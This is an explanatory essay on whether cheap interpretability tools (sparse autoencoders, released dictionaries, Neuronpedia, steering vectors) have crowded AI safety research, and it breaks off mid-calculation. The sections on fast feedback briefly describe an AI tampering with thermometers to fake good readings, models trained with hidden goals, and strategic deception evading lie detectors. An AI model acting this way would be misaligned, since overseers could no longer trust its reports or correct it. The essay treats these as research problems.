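# Open tools, cheap experiments and crowding in AI safety research

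## The methods and the claim about crowding

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, error, or the pursuit of aims their developers never intended. Some work on scalable oversight, studying how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Others work on AI control, looking for ways to limit the damage a model could do if it were acting against its users. Many work on mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations.

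Some of these topics are much easier to start on than others. Several people in the field suspect that this is partly why the easy ones are popular, and that they may be more popular than their promise warrants. A commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said interpretability is popular because researchers can make progress, run well-scoped projects and "have a tight feedback loop". The feedback loop is the cycle from an experimental idea to a result that informs the next idea. John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with the joke that gave the streetlight effect its name, in which a man looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

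Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that one should expect his field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised the reasons as the romance of understanding alien minds, better teaching materials than newer safety topics have, and lower computing needs. Only the last two concern the effort or money the work takes, and the romance would attract people even if the experiments were expensive.

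### Activations, features and what researchers do with them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by passing lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, billions of numbers set during training, determine that arithmetic. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of text. Anyone who has the parameters can print out every activation, though working out what the numbers mean is harder. They can also change an activation midway through the computation to see how the output changes. Interpretability researchers outside the large companies therefore depend on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

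Suppose a model is reading a French recipe and the activation at one of its middle layers is (2, 5, 3), though real activations have thousands of entries. Inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals little, because the middle number might be high for French text and also for text about food. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* how early work on single neurons ran into this problem. Neurons are "polysemantic", which means that one neuron responds to several kinds of thing.

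Researchers therefore look for directions. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to stand for one concept. Suppose (1, 1, 0) stands for French and (0, 1, 1) stands for food. The activation then comes apart neatly:

(2, 5, 3) = 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1)

The text is French with strength 2 and about food with strength 3, which add up to the puzzling 5 in the middle. Whether real concepts behave this well is an open question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat straight-line features as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also say that, besides fitting well, a feature should predict the concept when it activates, and changing it should change the model's behaviour.

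In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that finds candidates for them. One half, the encoder, turns an activation into a list of strengths, one for each direction in a large learned set called a dictionary. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. The dictionary usually holds several times as many directions as the activation has numbers, but only a few should be active for any one piece of text. In the standard version, training minimises

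(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where the constant λ sets how heavily many or large strengths count against the result. Suppose the dictionary for the recipe holds five directions: French, food, and one for each of the three positions in the list. Using the single positions, the SAE can rebuild (2, 5, 3) perfectly with strengths 2, 5 and 3, which sum to 10. Using French and food it can do so with strengths 2 and 3, which sum to 5, so training favours the second description. (SAE designers usually fix every direction's length at one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by pairing small strengths with long directions. On that footing the comparison is about 7 against 10, and French and food still win.)

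The penalty also pulls strengths below their true values. With λ at 1, the best strengths in the five-direction example are about 1.8 and 2.8 instead of 2 and 3. Several later designs use a separate rule to decide which features are active, partly to avoid this.

Training an SAE produces a set of numbered directions without names. To label direction 4,071, for example, a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The label "French" is one such hypothesis. Training an SAE on a sizeable model takes substantial computing power, which others can avoid by downloading released dictionaries, the trained SAEs that some groups publish. Feature browsers, websites such as Neuronpedia, show what activates each feature and let visitors test it or steer with it.

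A probe starts with a concept and looks for where the network represents it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this approach from methods such as SAEs, which break a network into parts and then ask what each part does. To build a probe for French, a researcher collects activations from texts labelled French or not French and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. In the example, the classifier might arrive at the weights (½, ½, −½). Applied to (2, 5, 3), these give 1 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 2, which is the French strength, because the food part cancels. If the cut-off is 1, the probe classifies the text as French. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels, and it can only find what the researcher thought to look for. Barez and colleagues warn that high accuracy in any probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

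One way to find out is to intervene. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the model's activations in order to change its behaviour. It can come from an SAE feature, from a probe's weights, or from a subtraction: average the activations over French texts, average them over comparable English texts, and take the difference. Adding four times the French direction to the recipe gives

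(2, 5, 3) + 4 × (1, 1, 0) = (6, 9, 3),

which has French at strength 6 and food still at 3. If the model really relies on that direction, its next sentences should be more firmly French. If nothing changes, the label was probably wrong, or the model does not use the direction at that layer. A success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the addition may have disturbed other things along the way, and Barez and colleagues accordingly count it as evidence of causal influence and not as an explanation of the mechanism.

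Steering requires no retraining. A researcher with an open-weight model and a vector can add the vector to the model's activations and read the new output straight away.

### Growth, concentration and crowding

Saying that a topic has become popular can mean at least three things. Growth is a rise in absolute numbers, such as papers or applicants. Concentration is the topic's share of a field's researchers or papers. Crowding is concentration beyond the point where one more researcher would do more good on another topic.

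The number of papers on a topic can grow while the field becomes less concentrated on it. Suppose safety researchers publish 100 papers in one year, 40 of them on steering, and 300 papers two years later, 90 of them on steering. The number of steering papers has more than doubled, but their share has dropped from 40% to 30%. Someone trying to keep up with the steering literature would have far more to read, even though a funder looking at the whole field would see a smaller share of papers on steering.

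Neither figure shows whether steering is crowded, because crowding depends on how much the next person would add. Suppose ten people on topic A have produced 100 units of useful work, but the obvious projects are finished and an eleventh person would add only 2. Two people on topic B have produced 10 units, and a third would add 4. Topic A is crowded even though it has produced twice as much per person, so a good record doesn't rule out crowding. A topic with a poor record may also be uncrowded, since every alternative might be worse.

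Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone planning a large investment in interpretability estimate the marginal gain in safety and compare it with other uses of the same resources. Nanda's advice in the 80,000 Hours interview also makes sense only if growth and crowding are separate. He wants more talented people in every area of safety, including his own, but thinks someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected one.

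### Four statements that have to be true together

The suspicion about cheap experiments is both that a topic is crowded and that easier entry caused the crowding. It holds only if the field became easier to enter, people came for that reason, they gathered on the topics where experiments are cheap, and fewer of them should have worked on those topics. Any of these could be false while the others are true.

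Entry cost means the money, computing, skill and time a newcomer needs before getting a first result. The clearest evidence that it fell would be a comparison of what the same experiment required at two dates, such as what it took to get usable features from a mid-sized model before and after someone published a dictionary for it. Entry cost must also have fallen more for interpretability than for other safety research. If coding assistants lowered it at the same rate for every kind of safety experiment, interpretability would have gained no advantage. The claim covers only particular experiments, since much of the field still has high entry costs. Barez and colleagues list computing, researcher time and slow iteration among the ordinary costs of mechanistic analysis. The claim would be false if the work had only moved to a later step, so that a newcomer could download a dictionary in a minute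 but needed as long as before to find out whether its features meant anything.

It is harder to establish whether people joined because experiments took fewer resources, since so much else changed in the same years. Language models became famous, mentoring programmes expanded, and companies started hiring. A rise in newcomers after a tool's release therefore proves little by itself. It would mean more if the rise were steeper in work on models with released dictionaries than in work on similar models without them, or if newcomers reported that they had weighed several topics and picked the one they had the resources to try. Evidence against the claim would include a rise that began before the tools existed, or an equally fast rise in topics where experiments still took many resources. The best evidence would come from an experiment that changes the resources needed to search in one place,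 leaves the rewards alone, and records where people go.

Any measure of concentration in mechanistic interpretability depends on how the field is defined and who belongs in the total. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in several inconsistent ways, and Barez and colleagues describe how scattered groups from language processing and computer vision came together under it. Part of any rise in the number of papers may therefore be old work with a new name. Many academics also study the inside of networks out of scientific curiosity, and interpretability has not drawn someone away from scalable oversight if that person would otherwise have left AI altogether. If the share of safety researchers working on interpretability stayed flat or fell under a fixed definition, that would be strong evidence against concentration, however many papers appeared.

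Most of the real disagreement is about the remaining judgement, that the topics with cheap experiments deserved less attention. Tests of the methods help here, because the case for adding people to a method weakens if it regularly fails to beat its baseline, the simplest existing way of doing the same job. Such tests usually rely on a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models and choose because success on it should track a larger goal. Critics can always dispute that connection, and even a clear result doesn't show how the topic compares with others. Nanda thinks that people in AI safety overrate how easily researchers can move between subfields. If he is right, some of those who crowd into interpretability would have contributed less anywhere else, so they chose correctly. He also points out that someone struggling to enter any part of the field may gain useful technical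 skills by learning some interpretability first, so a beginner's project can be worth doing even if its result has little value.

Nanda says he was right to see how far the ambitious programme of fully understanding a network could go, and also that the programme has not worked out very well. Both can be true, so a critic who wants to show that concentration was a mistake has to argue from what researchers could reasonably have known when they chose what to work on, not just from how the work turned out.

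No single kind of evidence covers all four statements. The tools themselves show what it takes to enter the field. Evidence on whether people crowd into the same areas when searching is easy comes from a formal model with a laboratory test and from the history of other sciences whose instruments became cheap. Counts of papers and applicants measure concentration. Evidence on motive and merit comes from researchers' own accounts, arguments about the value of fast feedback, and tests of what the popular methods achieved.

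## What libraries, released dictionaries and feature browsers made cheap

In *MURANO*, a group based at the Technical University of Darmstadt (Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026) described how to find the feature for California in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, and how to steer with it. They ran six sentences containing "California" through the model and used a released dictionary to turn the activations into feature strengths. They ranked eight candidate features by how strongly each responded to the word and chose feature 1466, the first candidate whose direction, read through the model's output layer, scored three variants of "California" above every other word. They then added that direction at layer 20 while the model continued four unrelated prompts.

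Excluding imports and setup, this takes 24 statements of code with SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, and 13 with Murano, the group's own library. Makou and colleagues say that such counts don't measure how easy a library is to use. Without the tools, the researchers would have had to write code to access the activations, train a dictionary, and find a way to search thousands of unnamed features. Different people made these steps unnecessary at different times, and some steps had required much more work than others.

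### Reaching the activations

Somebody has to train a model before anyone can study it, and companies that release open-weight models have already paid for that. What remains is fitting the model into memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters takes up

2,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 4 GB.

Gemma 2 2B actually has 2.6 billion parameters, so it needs 5.2 GB of memory at two bytes each. A good gaming graphics card can hold that with room to spare.

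Most researchers run these models in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. To reach an activation, they attach a hook, a short function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the network runs. The hook can copy or overwrite the numbers passing through. According to Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, early mechanistic interpretability relied on handwritten hooks.

Typing out PyTorch hooks never took much effort. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows the same experiment written with hooks and with the paper's library, nnsight. The experiment sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to a fixed value, so that the model completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". The intervention takes six lines with hooks and three with nnsight.

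The harder part was knowing where to attach the hook and whether it had worked. Dumas points out that the standard code for GPT-2 and for Llama keeps the layers under different names, so an experiment written for one visibly fails on the other. But an update to Hugging Face Transformers, the collection of model code that most researchers use, changed the form in which Qwen and Llama layers return their activations, and this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

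Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, where he had used Garcon, an internal tool for exploring models. He found little like it outside the company. TransformerLens rebuilds each supported model under one naming scheme, so a researcher can save or edit any activation by giving its name. Nanda said he wanted to shrink "the gap between having an experiment idea and seeing the results" and make research feel like play. He also wrote that lots of important open problems "can be solved with a small model in a Colab notebook". Colab runs code on Google's machines from a browser window, so on this view a beginner needs no special hardware.

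TransformerLens gave outsiders something close to the engineering that employees of one company already had. Critics of the field dispute whether the problems small enough to study in a notebook are important. Somebody still has to adapt the library by hand to each new model design, and Dumas notes that a rebuilt model can differ slightly from the original.

nnsight works on the original code instead, and it also lets researchers run an experiment on someone else's machine. It records the experiment as a list of operations and can send that list to the National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded and lets many people experiment on the same copy. One extra setting in the code does this. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits, far more than any single graphics card holds, and a user of the shared service needs none of it.

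Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because they thought running costs were distorting the field. They looked at 184 interpretability papers from an earlier survey and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then, so they concluded that engineering barriers were part of the reason. This is some evidence that researchers study what is easy to run. But it only concerns which models they choose, and people who use small models because large ones are awkward to run might have picked interpretability anyway.

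### Paying for a dictionary once

The California experiment also needs a dictionary. Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304 numbers, and the smallest dictionaries for it hold 16,384 features. The encoder and the decoder are each a grid of 16,384 by 2,304 numbers, the same shapes that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists for its own SAEs. Together they come to

2 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 75.5 million parameters,

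plus a few tens of thousands of smaller settings. At four bytes each that is a file of about 300 MB, which downloads in minutes.

Making the file took far more. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how Google DeepMind trained the dictionaries. Each one of this size learned from the activations of 4 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The team stored activations at four bytes per number, so at a single layer the training data for one dictionary filled

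4,000,000,000 × 2,304 × 4 bytes ≈ 37 TB,

or more than 100,000 times the size of the file that users download. Someone looking for California runs perhaps a hundred tokens through the model.

A well-equipped university could still have trained one dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues report that, for a larger dictionary with about 131,000 features, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours once the activations were on disk.

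Very few groups could have made the whole set. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models and selected layers of a third, with more than 400 SAEs in the main release and more than 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. The team used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations. They wanted every layer because tracing a computation through a whole model requires a dictionary at each step.

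Loading one of the released dictionaries now takes a single call to SAELens. The sample code on the download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to *Gemma Scope*, consists of an import and a command naming the release and the dictionary.

Suppose making a set of dictionaries takes F in resources, using it takes u, and n groups want to use it. If each group trained its own, the total would be n × (F + u). With one release, the total is F + n × u, and each newcomer needs only u instead of F + u. The computing part of u is close to zero for something like the California search, but u also includes the researcher's time, which a download reduces much less. Google DeepMind had spent F whether or not the dictionaries turned out to be useful, so a newcomer can't tell from the small u whether they were worth making.

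A full paper takes more computing than a demonstration, but still not much. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of whether SAEs produce stable sets of features, details its computing. Everything ran on one machine with four RTX 3090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers from 2020. The main items add up to about ten days, including one day spent training SAEs for toy models. For the real language models, the researchers used SAELens, TransformerLens and dictionaries that other people had released.

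This saving applied specifically to SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues contrast them with steering vectors and probes, which had never needed many resources to make. Gemma Scope may help explain why people work on SAEs but not why they work on probes, for which the libraries and open-weight models are the more plausible influence.

It also applied only to certain models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained models to have odd habits and tested whether interpretability methods could detect them. Its SAE experiments used only versions of one small Gemma 3 model, because ready-made SAEs existed for only a limited set of models. Other groups have added to that set. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) released dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones but only the first nine layers of the largest.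 Each layer needs its own SAE, and larger models have more layers and longer activation vectors, so the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still describes training good SAEs at scale as expensive.

### Finding a feature without writing code

A dictionary of 16,384 numbered directions doesn't include a list of what each one represents. Looking at each direction for one minute would take a person about 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Neuronpedia now does most of this work.

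Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that it was once a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of what neurons respond to. They contributed more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. The game was fun but served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin and the researcher Joseph Bloom rebuilt the site around SAEs.

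According to its announcement, the new Neuronpedia was meant to save researchers from having to produce and store a page for every feature, generate explanations automatically, and run servers so that people could try features on new text. A visitor can now search for features related to "California", test them on new sentences, and steer a model with the best one. All this can be done "with no setup and no GPU", according to the site's *Introduction*.

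Visitors to a feature browser still have to decide whether a label is right. Lin and Bloom admitted in 2024 that their automatic explanations were "not currently amazing". They also said that if SAEs turned out to be no good, they hoped their work would help people find that out as soon as possible. I think this is an argument for cheap tools, because a method that only three companies can afford to test is hard to discredit.

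Anthropic made it easier to study a harder question: how a feature came to be active. In May 2025 it released a library that draws attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to one another and to the model's next word after a given prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two members of its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with developing the library. The graphs rely on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what one block of the network computes instead of reconstructing a single activation. Transcoders are the most expensive component, but Google had already trained those for Gemma 2 2B as part of Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia hosts the graphs and lets anyone make one for their own prompt, change a feature's strength and see how the output changes.

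The tool supported only a few models at first. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced a version that uses nnsight to work with any model in the Transformers collection, although each model still needs its own transcoders.

### Problem lists and courses

A newcomer with a library and a dictionary still needs a project, and finding one is often harder for beginners than the code. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) listed projects and graded them by difficulty. He expected an A problem to take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and a B problem at least several weeks. C problems could fill an internship of two or three months, and D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed a plan. Jay Bailey, a reader, put all the problems in a spreadsheet where people could sign up for one and look for collaborators.

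Nanda was writing for people entering the field, so he looked for "concrete problems where I think it'd be easiest to get traction". He added that many impactful directions were less concrete and that he had not focused on them. He also starred the problems that excited him most, so the list did not reflect ease alone. But a beginner who assumed that this well-known list was representative would have got a distorted view of the field. In July 2024 he added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, partly because it left out SAEs.

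In September 2025 he advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and then to work in sprints of a week or two. He said they should learn to use an SAE but didn't need to learn to train one. One of his exercises is to make a steering vector for happiness, which takes 64 short prompts and a little code. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then takes the difference between their average activations. The student adds this vector while the model writes and asks another language model to rate how cheerful the results are.

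Nanda also warned that skills develop at very different speeds. Students get feedback on writing and debugging experiments within hours, but feedback on their research ideas takes months. Better tools mostly help students learn to write and debug experiments faster.

For coding, he sent people to ARENA, a course of programming exercises for aspiring safety researchers. Its interpretability chapters teach students to read activations, intervene on them and use released SAEs. This is the advantage in teaching materials that Wiblin mentioned, and it may matter as much as the computing, because a free dictionary is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to do with it.

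### A second suite from a team that had changed its mind

On 19 December 2025 Google DeepMind released a much larger set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times what the first release needed, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The dictionaries cover every layer of ten models, five of them tuned for chat, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

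By then the team had stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs, after disappointing results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges this in its opening summary but says the team hopes the tools will still be useful to the community. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" but still wanted to use the tools to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour. Some of the problems they suggested to outsiders would help check whether the dictionaries were worth using, such as testing SAEs against simple baselines and comparing steering by SAE feature with ordinary steering vectors.

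So the release was consistent with the team's views, but it made SAEs easier to use in the same year that their best-known supplier lowered its expectations of them. According to a footnote in the announcement, ARENA would replace the 2024 dictionaries with the new ones in its teaching material. Callum McDougall, who led the work on the suite, also wrote ARENA's tutorials. Students would keep learning the method, now with better tools, and anyone who judged its prospects by the quality of those tools would have been misled.

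The release also shows why it is hard to work out what the tools caused. McDougall and colleagues say they trained the suite "in response to a surge of recent work using SAEs". Growing research activity can lead to new tools as well as result from them, which is another reason not to read much into a rise in papers after a release. Neuronpedia also follows existing research, since its stated practice is to host new methods as research groups publish them.

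### What was free by late 2026, and what wasn't

When Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025, the site held data on 11 models. By October 2026 it listed about 40, counting base and chat versions separately, ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors could search 50 million features and other directions. The dictionaries came from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI, university groups and a few prolific individuals. Funders including Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic covered costs that visitors did not have to pay.

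SAEs were by then only part of what it offered. The dated posts on its blog, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, show new tools arriving every month or two during 2026:

- In January it added the Assistant Axis, which shows a model drifting away from its usual persona as an assistant.
- In May came natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English sentences.
- A browser for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, followed in June.
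- July brought the Jacobian Lens, which displays the concepts a model has in mind at each token.

Anthropic or its fellows contributed to all four. A newcomer who lost faith in SAEs could therefore switch to another method on the same website without repeating the effort of getting started. This weakens the idea that free dictionaries kept people using one technique, though it gives them no reason to leave interpretability.

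Larger models also became easier to work with. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) released the software that runs Neuronpedia's own experiments. He reports that it runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash at more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library. It offers the same 34 points of access in every model it supports. His team also found errors in several other tools when comparing their outputs with its own.

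Outsiders can't use these tools on the strongest commercial models, because their owners keep the parameters secret. The largest open-weight models are available but hard to work with. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes running standard methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Its engineers had to modify the software that serves the model before they could collect activations in a single overnight run. NDIF can run a model like Llama 3.1 405B for users who don't have the memory for it, but Neuronpedia listed no dictionary for that model, so a California search in it would have to start from a probe or a steering vector.

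Storage is what makes long runs by AI agents expensive. Suppose an agent built on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B works through a million tokens of instructions, files and its own notes. Saving its activations at one point in each of 26 layers, at four bytes per number, takes about 240 GB, and a more capable model would need several times that. The software isn't ready either. Makou and colleagues say that Murano handles limited stretches of text from one model, and they leave agents that use tools and keep a memory to future work. Much safety research now concerns such agents, so the cheapest experiments use systems that differ from the ones that worry people most.

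Checking a result also stayed slow, even on the small model. Makou and colleagues note that their selection method doesn't show that feature 1466 responds only to California. They tried steering at strengths of 150, 420 and 2,000. At 420, two of the four outputs contained broken or repeated fragments of words, and at 2,000 all four ended up repeating "California" or "Sacramento". They concluded that a large fixed push can overwhelm the model and that their examples don't show coherent control of its topic. Getting that far took 13 statements of code, but finding out what the feature does, and whether any strength steers the model usefully, would take many more prompts and a good deal of judgement.

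### Coding agents

Since 2025, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) have saved researchers effort more generally. Developers of interpretability tools welcomed them early. In March 2025, Lin reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had built a working steering app from Neuronpedia's parts after a single prompt. He expects people to use the interp-engine library the same way, by naming it in their instructions to an agent.

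But an agent that can write a steering experiment can also write a test of whether one model can supervise another, or a simulation of a model trying to evade its monitors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents working inside the company completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

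These are OpenAI's own tasks, and few newcomers have a budget close to that of OpenAI, whose median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Still, the results suggest where outsiders might gain least from agents. OpenAI's agents did worst at rewriting inference code, which Goodfire had to do for its work on the trillion-parameter model. A California search on a small model needs only a few calls to a well-documented library.

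Between 2022 and 2025, the libraries, dictionaries and browsers made research easier in interpretability specifically. Coding agents make almost any research that consists of writing and running code easier, and they may help most in topics that never had a library like TransformerLens, where newcomers used to build everything from scratch. If so, interpretability's lead in ease of entry has probably been shrinking since then, even as its own experiments kept getting easier.

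## Whether fast feedback is a good reason to choose a topic

A steering experiment gives a result within seconds, while someone working out how people could trust an AI system that knows more than they do may go months without learning whether an idea was any good. Steering is more pleasant to work on, but that doesn't show that fast feedback makes a topic a better choice for someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI.

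John Wentworth thinks the preference for quick results has led the field badly astray. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that researchers mostly tackle easy problems "rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He says proving this would take hundreds of pages, so he takes it as given and spends the essay on how it could have come about.

### How easy problems keep their researchers

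Wentworth imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob spends the same time on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues, and funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is producing something but can hardly measure whether it matters.

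This filter can concentrate a field on easy topics even if newcomers have no preference for them. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second are still there after a year, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. Cheap experiments could thus shape a field by affecting who stays, and a survey asking newcomers why they chose their topic would not detect this.

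Wentworth points out that the easy topics might still be the right ones, since the filter selects them whether or not they are valuable. He also thinks companies filter ideas about risk. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first and consults two respected safety thinkers will tend to adopt whichever one's views leave more room for racing ahead.

### Carol and the sensors

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees individual newcomers turn away from hard problems before any funder has had time to discourage them. His example is Carol, who starts on the same problem as Alice and notices a difficulty with sensor tampering.

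Suppose an AI system runs a cold store for vaccines, and its owners judge it by the thermometer readings. The system can keep the readings at 4°C by cooling the store or by tampering with the thermometers, and anyone who sees only the readings can't tell which it is doing.

Carol reasons that if people can't see the failure, they can't fix it and try again, which is how engineers deal with most faults. They also can't check a proposed solution, because a system that tampers would pass the same test. More training doesn't help, since the system earns the same reward whether or not it tampers. She then wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. On Wentworth's account, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin, and she goes back to something easier.

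She comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that removes the difficulty and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is still useful progress, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problem themselves. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He sees little point in rebutting these reasons one at a time, since someone who has flinched from a problem will always find another reason.

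This makes his diagnosis hard to test. Competent scientists also simplify problems, and an outsider can't easily tell whether Carol flinched or made a sensible decision. Alice's case has a similar weakness, since a few months without progress is weak evidence that a problem is intractable, and Wentworth stipulates that she was right to conclude she had no traction.

His remedy is to recruit different people. He blames the effective altruism movement's student clubs, which he says have mostly brought in typical science and engineering undergraduates. He wants people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience tend to see ways into the hard problems at once, and he wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He cites the attendees of ILLIAD, an alignment theory conference, many of whom he says were making progress. But Bob also feels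 that he is making progress. A physicist's sense of having found a way in is quick feedback too, and someone has to check whether it is more reliable than Bob's.

### The case for working where results come back

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chose problems by how much they mattered for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argue that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with feedback loops makes faster progress for the same effort. They would argue the same even if AGI were 20 years away. The team writes that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark". Researchers easily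 fool themselves, and without an outside check they can spend years on a mistaken idea.

The team thinks a project should have a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a North Star, and should get its quick feedback from a proxy task that tracks progress towards that goal. It recommends asking whether success on the task would convince you that you had got closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team made a version of this mistake in 2024, when it judged SAEs largely by how well they reconstructed activations.

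Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave a broader defence in a reply to Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Ngo objected to demanding a clear use for research in advance. He argued that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thinks alignment researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and too little looking for investigations that would give them useful feedback about the world.

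Charbel-Raphaël's later review of his own post gives this some support. His friends had tried the general idea behind SAEs and it hadn't seemed to work, so he was surprised by how well SAEs did and decided he had been too confident. He still saw large problems with them and stood by his view of the field's priorities. Ngo agreed that people were probably overweighting interpretability, given the share of junior researchers' projects devoted to it. Someone could therefore accept Ngo's whole argument for feedback and still think the topic is crowded.

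The value of working on a harder problem also depends on who would do it. People tend to do poor research when they make no progress, especially if they aren't sure what they are trying to solve. Suppose progress on sensor tampering is worth five times as much as progress on steering, but a particular engineer would get only a tenth as far with it. Moving that engineer would halve the value of their work. Nanda also expressed doubts in his 80,000 Hours interview about how easily researchers can change subfields. These points suggest that making an important problem easier to work on may achieve more than urging people to be braver about it, though they don't justify picking a problem because it is easy.

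A topic that gives no feedback today may only lack tools, and researchers can sometimes build them. For example, a researcher who suspects that an ordinary model has a hidden goal can't look up the answer. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Google DeepMind recommends as a pattern for proxy tasks, one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to extract it. Because the first group knows the goal, an investigator who names the wrong one can find out the same day.

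Someone first has to develop the tools and experiments that make fast feedback on a problem possible. They may have nothing to show for a year or more, so funders who reward only steady output would drop them, along with researchers whose topics give slow feedback. Some important problems may also have no convenient experimental version.

### A hundred cheap trials or ten costly ones

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how speed trades off against validity. Suppose a researcher has time for either 100 quick trials or 10 slow ones. Each trial scores a different project idea, and the researcher pursues the idea with the highest score.

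The ideas' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do the scores. The correlation between score and value is r. At r = 1 the scores rank the ideas perfectly, and at r = 0 they are useless. With values and scores jointly normal, an idea that scores s has an expected value of r × s, so

expected value of the chosen idea = r × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from the standard bell curve. If the cheap trials have r = 0.1 and the costly ones have r = 0.5, then

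100 cheap trials: 0.1 × 2.51 ≈ 0.25

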